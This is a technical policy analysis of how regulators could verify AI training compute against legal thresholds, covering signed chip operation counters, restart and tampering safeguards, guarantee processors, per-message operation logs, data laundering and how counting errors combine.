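The formula gives too low a result when a developer fine-tunes only some of the parameters, because the software then skips part of the backward pass. It also omits the forward passes that produced rollouts and synthetic data, so the verifier would have to add those from the labels. The chip can't calculate B by itself, because its counter records both forward and backward passes as matrix multiplications. The verifier needs a description of the program that shows where each matrix came from, and some way to check that description.

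#### Accounting for the remainder

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of compute use into two tasks: confirming that the declared work happened as described, and confirming that there was no undeclared work. Labels and job records mostly help with the first. For the second, the verifier needs compute accounting, which subtracts everything the operator has explained from everything the chips did.

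A verifier who starts from chip-hours also needs to know how efficiently the declared job could have run. Otherwise an operator could declare an MFU of 30%, run the job at 40%, and use the spare quarter of the time for something else. Baker and colleagues say that estimating the best possible utilization for a given job and cluster is an open problem. Counting executed operations avoids much of this difficulty, because the count would include the hidden work even though it added no chip-hours. The operator would then have to pass that work off as recomputation or lost steps.

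### Who bears the errors

A developer whose count is too high may have to meet duties for a model that the law doesn't cover. If the corrected total is too low, the public bears the risk from a model that should have been subject to those duties but wasn't.

| Source of error | Effect on the total | Size in the running example | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating chip-hours as work at full speed | Too high | 2.5 times | Developer |
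| Counting full recomputation | Too high, if the law excludes it | 33% | Developer |
| Counting steps lost to failures | Too high, if the law excludes them | About 3% | Developer |
| Counting hardware tests | Too high | Up to 0.26% | Developer |
| Counting customer service, evaluations or simulations | Too high | No fixed limit | Developer |
| Accepting a false claim of full recomputation | Too low | 25% | Public |
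| Accepting training labelled as other work | Too low | No fixed limit | Public |
| Leaving out private synthetic data or rollouts | Too low | 6% if the chips spent six days on them | Public |

A count without deductions is nearly always too high, as long as it includes every chip that worked on the model. Errors that make a count too low come mainly from deductions the operator requests. Requiring the operator to prove each deduction therefore seems reasonable, since the operator has the records and benefits from the deduction.

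This rule would be too harsh without labels. A company that used 30,000 H100s only to answer customers, at 10% of their peak speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about 13 months. It should be able to deduct that work by showing an auditor a sample of its jobs, without having to explain every operation.

The developer also needs to prove only enough recomputation to bring the count below the threshold. For the model that needed 0.8 × 10^26 operations but produced a count of 1.07 × 10^26, about 0.27 × 10^26 operations were recomputation. Proving a little over a quarter of that would bring the count below 10^26.

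## Protect the counter and sign its report

A signed count is of little use if the operator can reset the counter, resend an old reading or substitute a reading from an idle chip. A session number, a fresh random number and a separate key for every chip prevent these three tricks. Nvidia's chips already use random numbers and individual keys to sign statements about their firmware, but not about how much they have computed.

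A signature can't show that the counter measured correctly, so the verifier also has to trust the counter's builder and the safeguards that stop the operator from tampering with it. For the European and state laws, the quickest adequate solution is probably to have the chipmaker's firmware protect the existing counters and sign their reports. A guarantee processor would be better where the operator is a government, but it is years away.

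### One signed report

No published standard seems to define such a report. The version below combines fields from Nvidia's existing attestation with the tallies that a regulator needs. Suppose the verifier wants a weekly reading from each of the 30,000 chips in the running example. The fifth reading from one chip would go like this:

1. The verifier generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip over the operator's network.
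2. The chip copies all its tallies at the same moment and puts them in a report with the nonce and the other fields in the table.
3. The chip signs the whole report with the private key in its hardware.
4. The operator forwards the report.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the status of the key, and compares the report with last week's.

| Field | Content in the example | What it prevents |
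|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The 256-bit number that the verifier has just sent | Sending an old report again |
| Chip identity | Chip 17,204 | Passing off an idle chip's report as a busy chip's |
| Firmware measurement | A hash of the firmware now running | Using altered firmware that undercounts |
| Debug state | Off | Changing the counter through a test interface |
| Session number | 3, the same as last week | Hiding a restart that cleared the counter |
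| Tallies by format | BF16: 1.20 × 10^21; all others: 0 | Converting the work at the wrong rate |
| Time interval | Day 28 to day 35 | Leaving out a period |
| Signature | Computed from all the fields above | Changing any of them afterwards |

The report takes up roughly 400 bytes, so a week's reports from all 30,000 chips come to about 12 megabytes.

To check the signature, the verifier needs the right public key. The chipmaker provides a certificate, a signed statement that this key belongs to a genuine chip. It can revoke the certificate if somebody extracts the private key, so the verifier must also ask whether the certificate is still valid. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a reference list of what the company's attestation covers, includes a second nonce for this query. Without it, an operator with a stolen key could replay an answer from before the revocation.

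The first nonce proves that the chip signed the report after the verifier sent that nonce, because nobody could have guessed it. The verifier also knows when it sent each nonce and when each reply arrived, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on the chip's clock to measure the week.

The tally was 0.96 × 10^21 in last week's report and is 1.20 × 10^21 now, so the chip has performed 0.24 × 10^21 operations in seven days. At its peak BF16 rate it could have performed 0.60 × 10^21, so the increase is plausible. A tally that fell, or rose by more than the peak rate allows, would indicate a fault or tampering. If a report is lost, the next one still includes that week's operations, because the tallies are running totals.

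#### Restarts

An ordinary register loses its value when the power goes off. If the chip stored its total only in such a register, an operator could cut the power just before each weekly reading and erase almost a week of operations from the count.

The chip can prevent this by saving its total to permanent memory once a minute, so that a restart erases at most a minute of work from the count. To bring the total in the running example below 10^26, an operator would have to erase about two and a half days of work on every chip. That would take about 3,600 restarts per chip, or one every 40 minutes for 100 days, and the session number would reveal them all.

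The session number must never go down. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar safeguard called rollback protection, in which a device accepts new firmware only if its version number is higher than the number stored in secure memory. The same kind of memory could hold the session number.

Restarts will also happen for legitimate reasons. In the guarantee processor proposal, devices might have to install a firmware update every three months, which probably means at least one restart during the 100 days. The verifier needs the expected firmware hash for each version and a rule for work lost between the last save and the restart. It could treat any unexplained gap as work at full speed. A week-long gap would then add 0.60 × 10^21 operations to the chip's total instead of 0.24 × 10^21, so the operator would gain nothing by causing the gap.

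### What a valid report leaves unproved

A report can pass all these checks and still contain the wrong count. If the designers forgot to connect the counter to one of the matrix circuits, or somebody cut the connection later, the chip would sign a total that was too low every week, and each report would be consistent with the last.

A verifier can find design mistakes by testing chips bought on the open market. It reads the counter, has the chip multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, and reads the counter again. The count should rise by exactly 137,438,953,472 operations. The verifier then repeats the test in every number format and in sparse mode.

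This test won't find tampering, because an operator can alter some of its chips and leave the rest alone. But physical tampering has to happen on a large scale to matter. One chip's count is only 0.003% of the total in the running example. To get below 10^26, the operator would have to erase the entire count of about 750 chips, or part of the count of many more. If inspectors examine n chips at random, the chance that they miss all 750 is about

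(1 − 0.025)^n

which falls below 10% at 91 chips. This assumes that tampering leaves traces that inspectors can recognize. For checking past work, Petrie and Aarne therefore consider it enough to put the chip in a tamper-evident enclosure, one that shows if somebody has opened it. They want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip only for guarantees about future use, where an operator might break the rules openly.

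Software attacks are more dangerous because a single flaw could let an attacker falsify the count on all 30,000 chips at once. The attacker would not need to open a machine, so inspecting the hardware would not reveal the attack.

### Three places for the counter

#### The performance counters already on the chip

Using existing counters requires the least new hardware. The H100 has the counters, the keys and a secure start-up process, so in principle new firmware could read the counters, keep running totals and sign them. Only Nvidia could supply that firmware, because the chip rejects any that Nvidia has not signed.

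Monfared and colleagues explain why nobody should trust the counters as they are. The H100 lets the host computer reset or forge them, and it has no sealed log for old readings. Its firmware is closed-source, so an outsider can't check how it handles the counters. They don't think confidential computing, an Nvidia mode that protects a customer's data from whoever runs the machine, solves the problem. Other researchers have reverse-engineered parts of it and broken its protection cheaply, and Nvidia says it isn't meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. Even when the mode works, it doesn't guarantee an accurate account of the chip's use.

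These objections differ in how hard they are to address. Nvidia gave the host control of the counters because engineers use them for debugging, and it could presumably take that control away in an update. Closed firmware is a matter of company policy, and a regulator could demand to inspect the code. Physical attacks are the hardest to prevent. Petrie and Aarne describe the most common physical attack on secure start-up, in which an attacker installs altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage just as the chip checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without protection against this, the altered firmware can pass the check.

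An AI company that did this to hundreds of chips would take a large risk, since its employees might report it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore recommends existing counters for domestic regulation where cloud providers cooperate, and guarantee processors for international verification. That division seems sensible, though a company just above a threshold may cooperate less than the recommendation assumes.

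#### A guarantee processor beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor together in a tamper-proof enclosure. Everything going into or out of the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can therefore observe the work, encrypt data and sign statements. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the signing key. The chip can no longer produce valid reports, and the verifier will notice that they have stopped. The circuit can also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently.

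The main advantage is that the guarantee processor would be open source, so outsiders could inspect its design. Governments or companies could agree on who has to approve its updates. The verifier would depend less on the AI chip's closed firmware, but would still have to trust the factory that made the processor and enclosure. Petrie and colleagues say the whole supply chain would need monitoring.

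Petrie and Aarne compare several ways to add the processor:

- On the AI chip itself, it would have the best access to the work, and an attacker would find it hard to alter signals that never leave the chip. This takes longest and needs the chipmaker's help.
- A separate device in a spare slot of the server could read the AI chip's memory. Its readings would pass through other components on the way, so a skilled attacker might be able to fake them. Nvidia's confidential computing also currently blocks this kind of access.
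- A modified network card could replace the ordinary one. Third parties might be able to build it without the chipmaker, but it would see the data moving in and out of the chip and not the arithmetic inside.
- Software on the server's main processor is the fastest to deploy. It can run in a protected area, but the AI chip's arithmetic happens outside that area.

There is no firm cost estimate. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would accept an increase in data-centre cost of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with high-level political support. For a data centre with 30,000 chips, 1–2% is about the cost of 300 to 600 more chips, including their share of the buildings and equipment. It is also unclear how much passing all of a chip's traffic through another processor would slow the chip down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published answer,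 and notes that a single guarantee processor is also a single point of failure.

#### Thousands of small blocks on the chip

Petrie's design with 10,000 security blocks limits use instead of reporting it. Each block controls a piece of logic that the chip needs. When a block's usage allowance runs out, the block stops that logic and the chip fails.

To renew the allowance, a block generates a nonce with its own random-number circuit, which takes only about 70 transistors. A regulator or other authority signs a licence in response. The block checks the signature with a public key wired permanently into the chip. The nonce prevents an operator from using the same licence twice.

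A public key can check signatures but can't create them, so these blocks alone cannot sign a count. Instead, the regulator estimates use from its record of the licences it has issued. If each licence allows one chip 10^20 operations, a chip in the running example would need 35 licences in 100 days, so the regulator would know that the chip had performed at most 3.5 × 10^21 operations. The actual figure is about 3.4 × 10^21. The estimate would be much less accurate for an operator that collected licences in advance and didn't use them.

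The design is robust because an attacker has to defeat many blocks to keep the chip working. But the blocks are spread over the chip's surface, with no single protective boundary around them. Licensing them could also take a lot of administrative work. If every block needs its own licence, renewing the licences on all 30,000 chips once would take 300 million signatures.

The party that issues licences can stop the chips by refusing to renew, which gives it far more power than a party that only receives reports. Checking a figure under the European or state laws doesn't require that power, so this design seems a poor fit for them. It makes more sense for export controls or a treaty that limits training.

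| | Existing counters with new firmware | Guarantee processor | Small security blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added hardware | Little or none | A processor and an enclosure for one or more AI chips | Up to 0.5% of an H100's transistors |
| What the verifier gets | A signed count | A signed count, or a statement such as "below 10^26" | An upper limit, from the licences issued |
| Maturity | Counters and signatures both exist, but separately | A design with open engineering questions | A circuit-level design |
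| Whom the verifier has to trust | The chipmaker, including its closed firmware | The makers of the processor and enclosure, and whoever approves updates | The chipmaker and whoever holds the licensing key |
| Main weakness | Designed for debugging, not for use against a dishonest owner | Single point of failure and unknown slowdown | Exposed across the chip |

#### How long new hardware would take

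*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-chip counting as still needing research and development, and cites an assessment that found no working prototypes. Its timetable comes from an earlier report led by Onni Aarne, which estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years for development and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

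Petrie and Aarne get a similar result of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They allow one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, then add 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to replace old ones in frontier training. They base the second figure on how quickly earlier generations lost their share of the world's computing power. Aarne worked on both estimates, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation.

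Both estimates count from when a chipmaker begins serious work. If one began in January 2027, it would finish in the second half of 2030 by the shorter estimate and in late 2034 by the longer one. Both dates fall after 2028, when Illinois will require its first audits. A firmware update could be ready much sooner and, unlike a new chip design, could cover H100s that companies already own.

A regulator may not need to wait until the new chips are widespread, though. The largest training runs tend to use recent chips, and a rule could require signed counts only from chips sold after a certain date. The regulator would then have to deal with clusters that mix old and new chips.

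### What existing products sign

#### Paid features and enclaves

Intel On Demand lets customers pay to switch on features built into a processor. Its metering certificates report how much the customer has used those features, which makes them the closest commercial precedent for a signed meter. But they measure the use of features on a general-purpose processor, not operations on an AI chip.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likens Intel On Demand to an enforcement proposal from the research organization RAND, under which an AI chip would drop to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. At 1% of their peak BF16 rate, 30,000 H100s would need almost 11 years to perform 10^26 operations.

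The meter could also run in an enclave, or trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or change. A program there could keep a record of a customer's use that both the customer and the cloud provider trust. Petrie and Aarne mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are using enclaves to create credible records of how a model was trained.

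An enclave on the server's main processor can create nonces and keep a log, but as Monfared and colleagues note, it can't ensure that the AI chip behaves correctly. If the chip supplies a false operation count, the enclave will securely store the false count.

Enclaves have a poor security record, too. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's best-known version, SGX, through attacks such as Foreshadow, which extracts secrets, and Plundervolt, which causes errors by changing the processor's voltage. An operator who wants to falsify a meter owns the machine and can spend months on such an attack. Commercial enclaves are usually meant to protect one customer from other customers or from the cloud provider, and one that does this well can still fail against its own owner.

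#### Nvidia's attestation

Nvidia's attestation is the most useful precedent, because the signature comes from the AI chip. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain that once the chip has loaded its signed firmware, the hardware prevents any change to that firmware until the next reset.

The verifier sends a nonce, and the chip returns signed measurements of its firmware and settings. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with reference values and, as NVIDIA explains, issues its own signed token with the result. The current list of claims includes the following:

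- the chip's hardware model and unique identity
- whether the nonce matches
- whether the certificates are valid, expired or revoked
- the versions of the driver and firmware, and whether the measurements match the reference values
- whether secure boot and the debug facilities are on

This attestation covers most of the fields in the weekly report above, but not the session number, the tallies or the time interval. NVIDIA lists no claim for operations, active cycles or hours of use. A regulator who received the attestation every day would learn that the chip was genuine and ran approved firmware, but not how many operations it had performed.

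The system also shows how much a regulator would have to rely on the chipmaker. Intel's attestation service can check the evidence with a local verifier instead of forwarding it to Nvidia's service, but Intel says this verifier still gets its reference values from Nvidia. If Nvidia approved firmware with a faulty counter, the verifier would accept it. A regulator could reduce this dependence by having independent engineers review the firmware and compute the reference values.

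Also, no update can replace a signature method that is fixed in a chip's circuits, so if researchers break the method, the operator would need new chips. A counter built in 2030 might still be in use in 2036, so its designers should choose a method they expect to last.

#### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centres, in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described the service as optional. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use it, so that the US Commerce Department could audit which chips they have and where those chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company aims to prevent smuggling.

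The service already covers more than 100,000 chips, over three times as many as in the running example. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* describes it as verifying each chip's location and authenticity. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not published enforcement procedures or penalties for providers that refuse. Neither article mentions a count of operations.

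Fleet Intelligence collects two kinds of data, and the chip's signature appears to cover only one of them. For the integrity check, the chip signs measurements with its own certificates, and Nvidia's attestation service returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia says the check runs daily or on demand. It is available only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so the H100s in the running example could not use it. Fleet Intelligence can still monitor them in other ways.

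The usage data come from an agent, a program on the host computer that reads the chip's sensors and sends the results to Nvidia. Nvidia lists dozens of these readings, including the chip's clock speed and the fraction of cycles in which the matrix units were active. These two are the main inputs for estimating operations from active cycles. Combined with the chip model and the number format, they could give Nvidia a fair estimate of how much a customer computes.

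That estimate would not be an attested count. NVIDIA says the chip signs the integrity measurements, but doesn't say that it signs the usage readings. The operator controls the host and could probably send false readings, particularly since the agent's source code is public. The list has separate fields for matrix work on integers, 16-bit numbers and 64-bit numbers, but none for FP8 or FP4, so converting active cycles into operations could go wrong in the way described earlier. The energy reading illustrates the problem of resets, because it is a running total that starts again whenever someone reloads the driver.

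The location check may also rely partly on data from the host. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays, but gives no technical details.

Fleet Intelligence still shows that a chipmaker can make attestation a condition of doing business and run it on a large scale. Adding operation counts to the signed measurements would be a much smaller step than creating the whole system. To add them, Nvidia would have to change the firmware, take control of the counters away from the host and decide whether to share the totals with regulators.

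### What the counts reveal

Nvidia's strongest protection for customers currently conflicts with counting, because a developer who trains a secret model under it has no usable performance counters. Nvidia says that when an H100 runs with confidential computing fully on, all performance counters are disabled so that attackers can't use them to infer secrets. There is a special mode for developers who need to profile their programs, but according to the Nsight Compute documentation, Nvidia doesn't support profiling in any confidential-computing mode.

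NVIDIA also supports attestation for chips running outside that mode, so a verifier could combine signed firmware measurements with working counters. The developer would then lose some protection for its data, which matters most when it rents chips from a cloud provider it doesn't fully trust.

The conflict seems avoidable with a dedicated counter. Nvidia disables the counters because someone with access to the host could take many readings and learn about the program from the pattern. A dedicated counter would reveal far less if only the signing firmware could read it and only a weekly total left the chip. The chip could also encrypt the report so that only the verifier can read it, although operators may object to a device sending out messages about them that they can't inspect.

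Processor makers have handled the same problem in different ways. Intel restricts access to performance counters for enclaves, which hampers monitoring, while AMD leaves them visible to the host, which can leak secrets. In *TEEcorrelate*, Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues propose a defence meant to keep the counters useful while limiting what they reveal. Their work concerns ordinary processors, but a counter for AI chips needs the same balance.

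#### From a count to the model's size

How much a count reveals depends mostly on how often someone reads it. In the running example, each training step takes about 25 seconds and 3 × 10^20 operations. With a reading every second from all the chips, an observer could probably see where one step ends and the next begins, because the chips pause to exchange results. If the observer also knew that each step processes 50 million tokens, the usual formula would give the number of parameters:

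P = 3 × 10^20 / (6 × 50 × 10^6) = 10^12

That is one of the figures the developer wants to keep secret. A weekly total doesn't show the individual steps, so it reveals only the product of parameters and tokens. Readings after every kernel would reveal even more than readings every second, since the count for a matrix multiplication is twice the product of its three dimensions.

Frequent readings would also show when training failed, when the developer moved to a new stage, and how efficiently it uses its chips. A regulator checking a total of 10^26 operations doesn't need these details, which competitors would like to know.

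#### Coarser reports

The simplest protection is to report less often. Weekly readings are enough to check the total, and the chip can still save its count internally every minute. However, the verifier then takes up to a week to notice a problem.

The chip can also round its tallies, but it should round the running total, not each week's increase. Suppose it rounds down to the nearest 10^19 operations, which is about seven hours of work. Rounding the running total keeps the error to at most 10^19 operations per chip, or 0.3% of the total in the running example. If the chip rounds each weekly increase, the errors add up and could reach about 4%, which is more than the gap between the example's training compute and 10^26.

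A guarantee processor could report even less. Petrie and colleagues suggest statements such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP", which reveal neither the exact count nor any technical details. The processors would have to combine their counts securely before signing such a statement for the whole model. For a law with a single threshold, this kind of statement would be the most private option.

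If the verifier could choose *X* each time, it could narrow down the total by asking repeatedly. Each well-chosen question halves the range of possible totals, so seven questions reduce it to less than 1% of its original size. The processor should therefore accept only the thresholds in the law, and perhaps a few others that the developer has agreed to.

Coarse reports make some errors harder to find. A verifier who receives only "less than 10^26" can't compare the tallies with active cycles, or notice that a chip's weekly tally exceeds what its peak speed allows. The guarantee processor could run these checks itself and sign the report only if they pass. The verifier would then depend entirely on the processor's code, so that code has to be open to inspection. If the firmware is closed, weekly tallies by format are the safer choice, even though they reveal part of the training method to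 the regulator.

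## Add up the chips that contributed to one model

To find a model's training compute, a verifier has to add up the work that every chip contributed to it, counting each operation only once. Adding up the signed reports from a list of chips is easy, but it gives the total for those chips, which may have trained several models or only part of one. To get a total for the model instead, Petrie and Aarne have designed a method that attaches operation counts to the data that chips send each other, but nobody appears to have built it.

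With either method, the random errors of individual chips almost cancel out across 30,000 chips, but an error that all the chips share does not cancel at all.

### The plain sum

Each chip's tally is a running total, so its contribution is the difference between two readings:

T = Σ (end_i − start_i)

The sum covers every chip i on the list. In the running example, 30,000 differences of about 3.4 × 10^21 operations add up to 1.03 × 10^26. The result is right only if four conditions hold.

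The list must include every chip that worked on the model, even for only part of the time. Operators replace broken chips, so more than 30,000 different chips will probably have worked on the model by day 100. If the operator replaced 2% of the original 30,000, the list should contain 30,600 chips. A list of the chips in the building on the last day would miss the 600 that the operator had removed. Those chips worked for half the run on average, so they did 1% of the total work.

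The list also has to cover every site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a cloud provider's records cover only its own machines, and that a customer can split its work among several providers. If three providers each supplied 10,000 chips for the running example, each would record 0.34 × 10^26 operations, far below the states' threshold.

The readings must also cover the training run without long gaps. If the first reading came an hour late and the last an hour early, the sum would miss two of 2,400 hours, less than 0.1%. A gap of several days would matter. A restart that cleared the tally would too, so the signed report includes a session number.

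All the reports must use the same unit. If a third of the chips counted multiply-accumulates and the verifier treated each one as a single operation, the total would fall by a sixth, to 0.86 × 10^26.

Finally, a chip that serves several jobs or customers needs a separate subtotal for each. Splitting a single count in proportion to time doesn't work, because jobs can run at different speeds. If a chip spends half the day training at 40% of its peak speed and the other half answering customers at 10%, training accounts for 80% of its operations, but a split by time would assign it only 50%.

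### Why the sum belongs to a cluster

Even a perfect sum doesn't show which model the work went into. Petrie and Aarne describe two ways for a developer to exploit this. In one, a company with its own data centre could claim that 80% of its compute serves customers and 20% trains models, when the whole facility is training one model. In the running example, the company would declare only 0.21 × 10^26 training operations.

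The company could also split one training run into consecutive parts and declare them as unrelated runs. Each of two 50-day runs would take 0.51 × 10^26 operations. If the second started from the first run's final parameters, training the final model took 1.03 × 10^26 operations in total. The chips' signed counts would be the same whether or not the runs were related.

A cloud provider might notice the false claim about customers, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly and the provider can see which machines communicate. It would have more trouble connecting the two runs, because the only link between them is a file of parameters, which the developer could carry from one to the other on a disk.

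### Sending the counts with the data

A chip's work can affect a model only if its results reach the chips that are training the model. Petrie and Aarne therefore want every message between chips to carry a record of the operations behind it. Their design places a component called an Interlock on the only path by which data enters or leaves the AI chip. The guarantee processor uses the Interlock to read incoming messages and add information to outgoing ones. The processor also needs a current count of the local chip's operations.

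The method has four steps:

1. The operator turns each chip off and on again, leaving it off long enough for its memory to lose its contents. No results from earlier work can then remain on the chip.
2. The Interlock generates a new session ID for itself and sets that session's count to zero.
3. When the chip sends data, the Interlock puts its entire log in front. The log lists every session it knows about, with the highest operation count it has seen for each.
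4. The receiving Interlock adds any sessions that are missing from its own log. For sessions already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The number of operations that could have influenced a piece of data is the sum of the counts in its log. Keeping the higher of two counts for the same session is safe because a session's count never falls, so the higher count already includes the lower one. A message that arrives twice or late therefore doesn't distort the total.

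Petrie and Aarne illustrate this with two chips. Chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back:

| Event | Chip A's log | Chip B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

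The correct total is 3,000. If each chip kept only a single running tally, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000, giving 5,000 because A's first 2,000 operations would count twice.

Real training would make this error enormous, because chips exchange results at every step. In the running example, each chip performs about 10^16 operations per step. Suppose two chips each kept a single tally and added the other's tally to it after every step. Both tallies would pass 10^26 after 33 steps, or about 14 minutes, although together the chips had performed only 6.6 × 10^17 operations.

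#### The size of the log

A chip's log entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID, 12 bytes for the count and one bit to mark the source as a chip. The log for a million sources therefore takes up about 30 megabytes, and the log for the running example takes up less than one megabyte. Petrie and Aarne consider even 30 megabytes insignificant, because chips typically send each other gigabytes of data.

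That seems right for large transfers, but for very short messages the log could be much longer than the data. They suggest that devices partway through the network could summarize groups of chips where necessary. The groups must not overlap, or the double counting would return.

#### Saved models and restarts

When data leaves the cluster, the Interlock can attach a signed certificate that contains the log. This would reveal the link between the two 50-day runs. The second run would load the parameters with a certificate for the first run's 0.51 × 10^26 operations, and the log would add those operations to the second run's.

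The detailed log also helps when a developer combines models with a shared history. Suppose two models start from the same parameters, which took 0.5 × 10^26 operations to train, and each then trains for another 0.25 × 10^26. Adding their totals gives 1.5 × 10^26, but this counts the shared operations twice. Using the logs to count them once gives the correct total of 1.0 × 10^26 for the combined model.

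Restarts after a failure need a clear rule. If the chips stay on, their counts include the training steps that the failure wiped out. If the operator turns them off and reloads the last saved copy of the model, the log in that copy ends before the lost steps, so those steps drop out of the total. Lost steps made up about 3% of the running example under the earlier assumptions, so the operator could get below 10^26 just by choosing how to restart.

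#### Data from outside the cluster

Training needs data that no chip in the cluster produced, such as text from the internet. A developer could disguise the results of another training run as ordinary data to hide the operations that produced them. Petrie and Aarne call this "laundering" and propose two defences.

One option is an audit of the incoming data. The Interlock logs the amount of data and its 32-byte hash. Later, the verifier checks that an auditor has inspected data with the same hash and found that people wrote it. The auditor could examine random samples and trace their sources.

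In the running example, the model's trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes in BF16, and the training data takes up about 68 terabytes at four bytes per token. Hidden parameters would make up about 3% of what the auditor saw, so roughly 80 random samples would have a 90% chance of including some of them. The auditor would still have to recognize them, and a careful developer would make them look like text.

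Baker and colleagues suggest further checks, such as comparing the data's statistics with those of normal text, or having the developer show where a passage appears in a public dataset. They warn that someone could also plant a hidden message in a public dataset. Accepting only old datasets would help, but models would then lack recent information.

The other defence is to delay the use of outside data. The developer registers the data's hash with an auditor or on a public blockchain, and can use the data only after a set time. Petrie and Aarne consider a system that halts every run at 10^26 operations and imposes a three-month delay. They calculate that reaching 10^27 by restarting from disguised parameters would require ten restarts and take at least 30 months.

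They think a delay of a few seconds might be enough against runs that try to cooperate secretly at the same time. Whether it is enough depends on how often the runs exchange results. A ten-second delay would make each 25-second step in the running example 40% longer if the runs exchanged results at every step, but would add less than 0.1% to the total time if they did so only every 500 steps.

Some data, including questions from users, has to get in quickly. Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts in without an explanation or a long delay, as long as the Interlock logs them so that they can't build up unnoticed. The limit has to be well below the size of a model, and the trillion parameters would fit into half a terabyte in a 4-bit format.

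#### Influence is not the same as legal training compute

The log covers all the work that could have influenced a model, which is sometimes more than the law counts. In distillation, for example, the parent model's outputs carry its log, including the operations used to train it. If the parent took 5 × 10^26 operations and the new model 0.3 × 10^26, the new model's log would total 5.3 × 10^26. The European guidelines let the developer leave out the parent's training. The verifier can subtract the parent's sessions because the log lists them separately, but someone has to identify which sessions they are.

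The log can also record less compute than the law counts. Petrie and Aarne note that it may omit work on messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic reasoning. If a chip generates 100 samples and sends the best ten, its count includes the work on all 100. But if it rejects every sample and sends nothing, its work never reaches the log. Under the European rules, rejected samples count when the dataset is private. A plain sum of the chips' counts would include them, so the verifier should keep both that sum and the total from the log.

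#### Long messages

A chip may start sending a message before it has finished calculating all of it. The log at the front would be out of date by the time the message ends. Petrie and Aarne propose adding an allowance to the local count in advance. If the chip exceeds the allowance while it is sending, the Interlock stops the message. The Interlock also holds back incoming data until the message is complete, so that new data can't influence the rest of it.

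These allowances don't build up over time because the receiver keeps the highest count instead of adding the counts together. In the running example, an allowance of one second at peak speed per chip would come to about 3 × 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of the total.

#### A trusted device at every chip

A plain sum misses the work of any chip left off the list. Using Interlocks helps because data from an unlisted chip arrives without a valid log, so the receiving device treats it as outside data that needs an explanation.

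A compromised device is more dangerous here than in a plain sum, where a false report from one chip changes the total by only 0.003%. The device that exports the finished model signs the certificate for the whole run, so an attacker who controlled it could delete the other sessions from the log and certify that the model took almost no training. The verifier should therefore compare the certificate with the other devices' logs and with the plain sum.

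Petrie and Aarne identify another weakness. To save time, each device would use the same key to encrypt its messages to all recipients. An attacker who took over one recipient could use that key to forge messages from the sender. The sender could partly fix this by occasionally signing a summary of its past messages with its private key, which it never shares.

Some network switches add up results from several chips as the data passes through. These switches would need their own trusted devices, since they have to decrypt the data and encrypt it again. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption also uses about 0.5% of an H100's computing capacity for traffic to the wider network, and 3% if it also covers the fast links between neighbouring chips.

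All of this is still only a design. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype guarantee device, but it measures power use. They estimate that an outside research effort would cost $10–100 million, and that deployment could follow in two to four years if the devices prove easy to integrate with existing hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the guarantee processor design would prevent double counting, but that assessment is based on the proposal rather than a test. Until such devices exist, verifiers will have to rely on the plain sum and the operator's labels.

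### How errors add up

Suppose each chip's count is typically off by 5%, and the error on one chip has nothing to do with the error on another. Some counts will be too high and others too low, so most of the errors cancel out. The typical error of the sum is

5% / √30,000 ≈ 0.03%

If every count is 5% too high for the same reason, nothing cancels and the total is also 5% too high. With both kinds of error, the relative error of the sum is approximately

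e = √(e_r² / N + e_s²)

where e_r is the random error of one chip, e_s is the error that all chips share and N is the number of chips. The formula assumes that all the chips do about the same amount of work. With a random error of 5% and a shared error of 1%, the result is almost exactly 1%. Making each chip's counter more precise would hardly improve the total.

Many errors in counting operations are shared across chips. Chips of the same model run the same firmware and do almost the same work, so a wrong conversion rate or a missing number format affects all of them. Padding raises every count. Using two kinds of chip in a cluster reduces the error slightly. If a 5% error affects only one kind, and that kind does half the work, the total is off by 2.5%.

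The verifier can measure part of a shared error by testing the counters. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has the same problem with its instruments. Its *Safeguards Glossary* describes calibration as comparing an instrument with known reference values, and says it should estimate random and systematic errors separately.

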